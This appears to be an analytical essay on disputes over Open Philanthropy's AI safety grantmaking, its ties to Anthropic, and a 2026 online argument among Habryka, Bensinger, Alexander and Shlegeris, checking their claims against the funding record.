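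The same commenter offered a more innocent explanation for the focus on evaluations. Open Philanthropy's staff might have been less certain of disaster than their critics, and have thought that AI could have many outcomes and that Anthropic might even solve the problem. People with those beliefs would fund evaluations without any bias. How they came to those beliefs would then matter, and Dickens's point about friendship is somewhat persuasive here, because people tend to trust the competence and good intentions of those they know well. But the grants would look the same with or without bias, and a government that wanted to regulate AI strictly would also need good evaluations.

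Muehlhauser defended the results, counting the companies' scaling policies, the chip export controls and the new government AI safety institutes as concrete progress. He said most of this progress came from people working behind the scenes for years. One person who replied guessed, without much confidence, that these efforts had done more harm than good. In particular, this person thought the scaling policies had been largely ineffective and had delayed regulation that did not depend on the labs to supervise themselves.

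Muehlhauser was blunter about the labs than Habryka's account would suggest. He wrote that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks, that their precautions were inadequate, and that his grantees criticised them too rarely. He also said that organisations to which his team had directed money regularly proposed policies that nearly all the companies seemed to oppose. When some readers doubted how common such criticism was, he posted roughly thirty links that a colleague had collected. A commenter questioned whether one person on the list, a journalist at Vox's Future Perfect section, was a grantee. After his colleague checked again, Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy had not funded Future Perfect and that both of its journalists on the list had been included by mistake.

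The list shows that Open Philanthropy's money did not buy silence. It is weaker evidence against Habryka, who had said that criticizing OpenAI was safe and that only outright condemnation of Anthropic carried a small risk. The list covered frontier companies in general, and the one item whose title names Anthropic is a critique of its interpretability research. A better test would be whether Open Philanthropy renewed a grantee's funding after the grantee publicly told Anthropic to stop.

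### The 2025 podcast

Habryka made his case at greater length in April 2025 in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, the podcast episode Van Nostrand recorded with Timothy Telleen-Lawton. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end of Habryka's.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a commenter objected that "more concerned about his reputation" was an oversimplification that made Moskovitz look bad, and added that Moskovitz had said so himself. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had confirmed the broad strokes and was uncomfortable with some of what they implied. The commenter then listed other possible motives, which appear in a second copy of the piece. Moskovitz might feel morally responsible for what his money did, find it draining to answer for grants he had no time to examine, and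 hope that other donors would share that burden.

Moskovitz's comments support all of these reasons, and reputation as well. Which reasons moved him matters when judging him, since few people would blame a donor for refusing to fund things he thinks are wrong. It matters less to an applicant, who faces the same unwritten limits whatever the reason.

Habryka also told a listener who thought he blamed only Good Ventures that he believed Open Philanthropy's effect was bad even leaving Good Ventures aside, though he was much less confident about that part. But he guessed that Open Philanthropy would "probably be good for the world" if Karnofsky were still running it. Another commenter had read about four years of its grants and found that almost all the grants likely to help with superintelligence dated from before Karnofsky left.

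This is evidence against the theory that ties to Anthropic caused the decline, because Karnofsky had the closest tie of anyone and both critics preferred the grants made while he was in charge.

### How Habryka's predictions turned out

In the Dickens thread, Habryka named many people and organisations that he thought could no longer get Open Philanthropy funding. He said he could not think of anyone who had shaped AI safety or rationality and could still get it. Some of these claims can be checked.

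| Habryka's claim in 2024 | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research probably could not get funding (he was "quite uncertain") | In 2026 Coefficient Giving committed more than $70 million to it over two years |
| ARC was not getting funding, because of a conflict of interest | Open Philanthropy funded it in 2022, and Muehlhauser said it would do so again, depending on ARC's needs |
| The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, could not get funding | Open Philanthropy had been its most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million and £13.3 million, but it closed in 2024 |
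| Open Philanthropy could not fund groups that worked on AI sentience | Good Ventures reopened the area in October 2025 |

Habryka was most clearly wrong about Redwood, though its 2026 grant doesn't prove that it would have succeeded in 2024, because by 2026 the funder had more money, a looser procedure and a greater sense of urgency. The grant does show that Redwood was not permanently blacklisted. The claim about the Future of Humanity Institute can't be tested, and Habryka explained that he had meant Open Philanthropy as it was in 2024, not when it funded the institute.

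His broader claim was too strong even at the time. One commenter called it "obviously false", since many early safety researchers had jobs at AI companies or in government and did not need the money. The commenter's examples included Geoffrey Irving, whose new organisation, Resolution, has since received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. Habryka soon accepted that Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman could probably get funding. He also clarified that by "unable to get funding" he meant funding for the work each person considered most important. This claim is more interesting but much harder to check, because a grant to someone on his list counts against it only if it paid for the work that person most wanted to do.

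Looking back, Habryka thought he had been too optimistic in almost all of his predictions about Open Philanthropy. A few months before SPARC lost its funding, he had given that only a 50% chance of happening, and he had not foreseen the restrictions on right-of-centre projects. Raemon, another LessWrong user, mostly agreed about Open Philanthropy but thought some of Habryka's predictions about Anthropic had been too paranoid.

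Someone then cited a case where Habryka had given a 20–25% probability to a hypothesis about conspiratorial behaviour, apparently involving a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic around the time of Altman's firing. Habryka agreed that the hypothesis now seemed mostly wrong, but said he had received only one or two bits of evidence against it. Each bit halves the odds, so two would bring 25% down to about 8%. He thought his predictions about Anthropic would also prove too optimistic, and suggested it might be a good time to make bets.

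## The dispute of 2026 over whether Open Philanthropy and Anthropic think alike

In April 2026, someone on X asked what bad things effective altruists had done about AI risk. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered that they had been a major early source of money and talent for two of the leading AI companies. He then accused Dario Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" of sharing a strange and perverse set of views. The argument spread to LessWrong, where Habryka joined in. Much of it was about whether Open Philanthropy and Anthropic shared a set of views.

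### Bensinger's charge and Alexander's defence

Bensinger attributed three views to the people he was criticising:

1. AI will soon be vastly more capable than humans, but a good scientist should not speculate about dangers that nobody can observe yet.
2. People who doubt that alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend) is tractable have to prove it. People who think governments could agree to slow down have to prove that too.
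3. People who worry about AI should play down their fears, so that they look credible and have influence when an opportunity comes.

He thought the second view reversed the normal rule in engineering, which is that engineers have to show that what they build is safe. He also thought typical scientists in the same position would have been more candid, because they are often bad at political games and know it.

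The blogger Scott Alexander replied that the charge was untrue. He pointed out that Karnofsky had called the situation terrifying and put the chance of disaster at 50%. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and wished the world had five to ten more years to prepare. Alexander thought they had not called the situation hopeless because they did not believe it was. He also blamed MIRI for introducing DeepMind to its funders and for getting Sam Altman and Elon Musk interested in AI. He argued that without Anthropic, the race would be between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, and none of them would do serious alignment work.

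Bensinger did not dispute the quotations, but he wanted to judge Anthropic by its average statement, weighted by how visible the company tried to make each one. Amodei gave the 25% figure when an interviewer asked him on stage, but told lawmakers that the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" made them hard to approach through policy. Bensinger thought nobody who expected powerful AI as soon as Amodei did could justify calling the risks distant.

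This is a good point about Amodei, but it has little to do with Open Philanthropy. Nearly all of Bensinger's examples came from Anthropic. His complaints about Open Philanthropy were that its bet on OpenAI had been a disaster, that it was entangled with Anthropic, and that people in and around it had contributed to a culture of "caginess" and "soft-pedaling". He quoted no one at Open Philanthropy being cagey or soft-pedaling.

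### Shlegeris's reply

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought both posts were confused about who believed what. He took "Open-Phil-ish people" to mean the researchers behind Open Philanthropy's work on misalignment in about 2022, such as Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith, Lukas Finnveden and Tom Davidson. None of them still worked there. Shlegeris talked to these people regularly, and he suspected that Bensinger had spent less than 40 hours in his life discussing the subject with them. He went through the charges one by one:

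| Bensinger's charge | Anthropic's leaders | Open Philanthropy's researchers |
|---|---|---|
| They refuse to speculate about future dangers | Reasonable, if simplified | False, as they had been thinking these dangers through for years |
| They demand proof from people who doubt alignment is tractable | "Somewhat reasonable" | False |
| They play down alarm to gain influence | Not very representative, since they don't see themselves as coordinating with others in AI safety | False in his experience, as they had never pressed him to play down his concerns |

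Shlegeris also thought Amodei put the risk of catastrophic misalignment below 5%, a position he called indefensible, and that the Open Philanthropy researchers generally put it higher. An estimate that low is compatible with the 25% figure, because Amodei worries about other disasters too. Alexander himself thought Amodei saw a fairly high risk of something like a permanent dictatorship. So the 25% figure doesn't show that Amodei shares Bensinger's main fear, that humans will lose control of AI.

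Open Philanthropy's published research supports Shlegeris on the first charge. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) summarises what his team investigated as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Cotra estimated when transformative AI might arrive by comparing it with biological systems, Davidson studied how quickly AI might then improve, and Carlsmith wrote about AI systems that scheme against their makers. These reports may be wrong, but they speculate at length about systems that did not exist when the research began.

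Shlegeris is not neutral, since Redwood is one of Coefficient Giving's larger grantees. But he knows the people involved much better than Bensinger does, and Carlsmith has independently described the same difference between his own views and Anthropic's.

### Habryka's case for judging the groups together

Habryka thought Shlegeris was defending the wrong people. He agreed that Bensinger's description was something of a straw man, but considered it reasonably accurate for Anthropic's leaders. He also thought it fitted his best guesses about what Berger and the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism believed. Another commenter objected that effective altruists and Anthropic's leaders were different groups, even if some ideas had passed between them. Habryka's answers amount to this argument:

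1. More than half of the AI safety talent in effective altruism works at Anthropic. He put the share at about 55%, counting more talented people for more.
2. Employees defer to their employers. Habryka called this "approximately the strongest common deference relationship we have".
3. Leaders' beliefs determine an organisation's priorities, even when many of its staff disagree.
4. The groups are therefore so intertwined that it makes sense to criticise them together.

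He also cited Karnofsky's job and marriage.

The 55% came from unpublished spreadsheets that Habryka had made over the years, though he had run the number by other people. Listing organisations and their full-time safety staff gave him a figure substantially above 50%, which he considered an overcount. A sceptical commenter asked whether he had included non-technical people, which could change the result a lot. If Anthropic had 200 technical safety staff and everyone else had 164, its share would be 55%, but adding 100 policy and community-building staff elsewhere would reduce it to 43%. No one can check the weights, because they depend on Habryka's opinion of each person's talent.

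Even a perfect count would show only where effective altruists work. Habryka needs to connect Coefficient Giving's own staff to Anthropic, and the count would not show what those staff believe.

### Carlsmith's move

Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and eventually led the team that investigated its big-picture beliefs about AI. He left for Anthropic at the end of October 2025 to help design Claude's character and the document that describes it. Karnofsky was already there, so two of the five researchers on Shlegeris's list now worked for the company, which is the sort of overlap Habryka had in mind.

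Carlsmith thought the job at Anthropic suited his skills, wanted to see more closely how companies develop frontier AI, and hoped to work with the people most likely to put alignment ideas into practice. He judged Anthropic to be net positive in expectation, but was less sure of this than he would have liked. He did not think this judgment settled whether he should work there, since a person can do good inside a harmful organisation.

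He also said he was "substantially more worried" about existential risk from misalignment than the median view at Anthropic, among both leaders and staff. He thought he might push harder for regulation than the company did. His case at the time of his move therefore supported the first step of Habryka's argument but counted against its conclusion.

On the second step, Carlsmith partly agreed with Habryka. He agreed that people absorb the views of those around them, and that owning equity in a company could make him less willing to harm its commercial success. He accepted that he was adding to the concentration of safety talent at Anthropic, which could lead to groupthink and make people less willing to criticise the company. Before joining, he negotiated the right to write about AI without Anthropic's approval, except about his work there.

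These precautions suggest that Carlsmith took the danger seriously, though he wrote about them before he started working at Anthropic. A better test of Habryka's claim would be to compare what Carlsmith writes about the company after a few years there with what he wrote before he joined.

### Deference outside Anthropic

Coefficient Giving's staff don't work for Anthropic, so employment can't explain why they would defer to it. Habryka cited Alexander as an example of deference outside the company, reading his reply as "majorly deferring" to Anthropic. But Alexander had given his own reasons for thinking the world was better off with Anthropic. He later largely agreed with Shlegeris that Amodei's position on AI takeover was indefensible, and described Amodei's worldview as "next door to our movement's". These remarks suggest that he had not adopted Amodei's judgement.

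Another commenter pointed out that Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, worked at Open Philanthropy. Few people would conclude from this that MIRI and Open Philanthropy think alike. People in the Bay Area often socialise and change jobs across organisations that disagree strongly. Habryka conceded that there were differences as well as overlaps, but still thought Bensinger had identified something both groups shared.

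His third step is more persuasive. Habryka had come to think that more people one level below Berger, Moskovitz and Amodei held reasonable views, but that this mattered "surprisingly little" for what became a strategic priority. The 2024 cuts fit this, since Good Ventures stopped funding Lightcone although many Open Philanthropy staff disagreed. However, the cuts show that a donor overruled staff, not that a funder's leaders adopted Anthropic's beliefs.

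Habryka's argument connecting the two organisations depended on what Berger thought. One person replied, without quoting Berger, that he did not expect vastly superhuman AI in the near future, so Bensinger's first charge did not describe him. Habryka, who did not quote Berger either, thought Berger accepted the possibility in the abstract but considered it inappropriate to speculate about it without empirical evidence, and so had no coherent view.

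Another commenter asked why Berger's opinions mattered, since Open Philanthropy had worked out its AI strategy years earlier under other people. Habryka replied that Karnofsky's views at the time were closer to Bensinger's description, though "still not an amazing fit". He also argued that a successor's beliefs are a better guide to the surrounding culture than a founder's. That may be true of the present, and Berger's views are the right ones to examine to understand what Coefficient Giving funds now. But they are a poor guide to why Open Philanthropy backed OpenAI in 2017 or what its researchers believed in 2022.

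### The argument over Cotra

Habryka also claimed that Cotra had said things "a few years ago" that resembled Bensinger's first and third charges. This was one of the few claims in the thread that could be settled using the public record, but the attempt to check it went badly.

A commenter who remembered nothing of the kind asked ChatGPT to search Cotra's report on AI timelines and her other writing. The closest match was a note that the draft was not Open Philanthropy's official view, with a request not to share it widely "in a low bandwidth way". Habryka objected that Bensinger had worded his charges to expose their flaws, so no one would have endorsed them as written. He had ChatGPT rewrite them in neutral language and search again. The third charge became advice to be "selective and disciplined" in presenting concerns about AI. This time ChatGPT answered "qualified yes" to the first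 charge and "strong yes" to the third.

The rewording made the claim much easier to satisfy, because almost anyone who writes for the public tries to be selective and disciplined, including people who want to sound the alarm as loudly as possible. One supporting example was Cotra's worry that too polished a report might increase interest in building more capable AI. That is a reason for caution, but it has nothing to do with gaining influence by seeming calm. Habryka agreed that the example was largely irrelevant and said he would not defend ChatGPT's claims.

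He remembered Cotra giving that impression and offered to look for quotations. He was about 75% confident that written evidence existed, as opposed to conversations or private documents that he would struggle to find. He said he no longer got this impression from her and had no complaints beyond some disagreement about strategy. Without the quotations, there is little reason to accept his claim about what she used to say.

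### What Bensinger and Alexander took back

Bensinger apologised for sounding harsher than he intended. He had thought effective altruism's effect on AI risk was slightly more likely than not to be positive, but had been answering a question about its bad side. He called his wording "needlessly confusing and sloppy" because it mixed the current views of Amodei and a few others with habits he traced to decisions by effective altruist leaders many years earlier. He also said that many past and present Open Philanthropy staff had very reasonable views, and was unsure how much to blame Open Philanthropy, effective altruists in Oxford, or MIRI and the rationalists.

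He did not withdraw his criticism of Anthropic or of the culture of soft-pedalling, and he still thought that much of effective altruism's work on AI risk functioned as a "talent pipeline" for the company. This charge is easier to defend than the original, because an organisation can send people to a company without sharing its leaders' beliefs.

Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. He had assumed its communications staff were speaking for the organisation, but Yudkowsky told him they were not. Alexander narrowed his complaint to the protest group PauseAI, Bensinger himself and, with some hesitation, Yudkowsky.

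Alexander's post upset Habryka more than anything else in the exchange, and he wrote that he was seriously considering giving up his work. He called it "gaslighting" to tell people who had faced pressure for speaking openly that no such pressure existed. Several commenters thought Alexander was sincere and that the word was unfair. Habryka corrected his initial reading that Alexander was dismissing the value of a short pause. Alexander probably meant the extra time the world would have had if safety-minded people had refused to work on AI. Habryka disagreed with that argument just as strongly.

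### Habryka's explanation: the pursuit of influence

One commenter suggested that Habryka was combining two separate developments at Open Philanthropy that could have quite different causes. Some of its researchers had long disliked how MIRI reasoned, and Moskovitz later decided that rationalists were a risk to his reputation.

Habryka thought they were "highly related". In his view, most of the trouble came from people seeking power for naively consequentialist reasons. They judged actions by expected results and valued influence because they could use it for good later. Someone who reasons this way has reason to stay close to a leading AI company and to drop grantees who might embarrass them. Habryka did not think this was unique to Open Philanthropy. He said some of the people best at resisting it worked there, and gave Karnofsky some of the credit.

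Elsewhere on LessWrong, one user recalled Muehlhauser telling him at MIRI's offices in 2014 to build the effective altruism community instead of the rationalist one, because it was "less cringe and higher prestige" and would appeal more to powerful people. If the memory is accurate, this way of thinking predates Anthropic by years and had supporters inside MIRI too. Another user complained that Open Philanthropy had once given MIRI only a third of the full amount and had openly said this was for signalling reasons. Someone who had been around in 2022 replied that they doubted Open Philanthropy had controlled what people believed about AI timelines.

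As further evidence, Habryka said he had predicted "things like the Dustin thing" without knowing Moskovitz's particular beliefs, mostly by watching Anthropic's position in the community change. But he admitted that he had not foreseen some of the restrictions, so he had predicted mostly the general direction. A simpler theory, that a rich donor grows cautious after public attacks, would have predicted the same direction.

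Moskovitz's 2024 explanation only partly supports Habryka, because political influence was one of several motives Moskovitz gave, and a donor could have the others without wanting power. Habryka's account of the cuts also became harsher. In 2024 he described applicants guessing at the wishes of a nervous donor. By 2026 he was saying the funding decisions were "very centrally" an attempt to punish people who did not communicate as strategically as Moskovitz wanted. A commenter who thought it "really sucks" that Lightcone had lost its funding still called Habryka's summary of the funder's conduct poor.

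The restrictions on right-of-centre work are also hard for his theory to explain. After the Republicans won the 2024 election, a funder that mainly wanted influence in Washington had an obvious reason to support conservative groups, yet Good Ventures kept its restrictions for almost another year. Habryka could answer that Moskovitz cared about his standing among Democrats, which would fit what he said in 2024. But if funding conservatives and refusing to fund them can both count as seeking influence, the theory explains little about which grants a funder will make.
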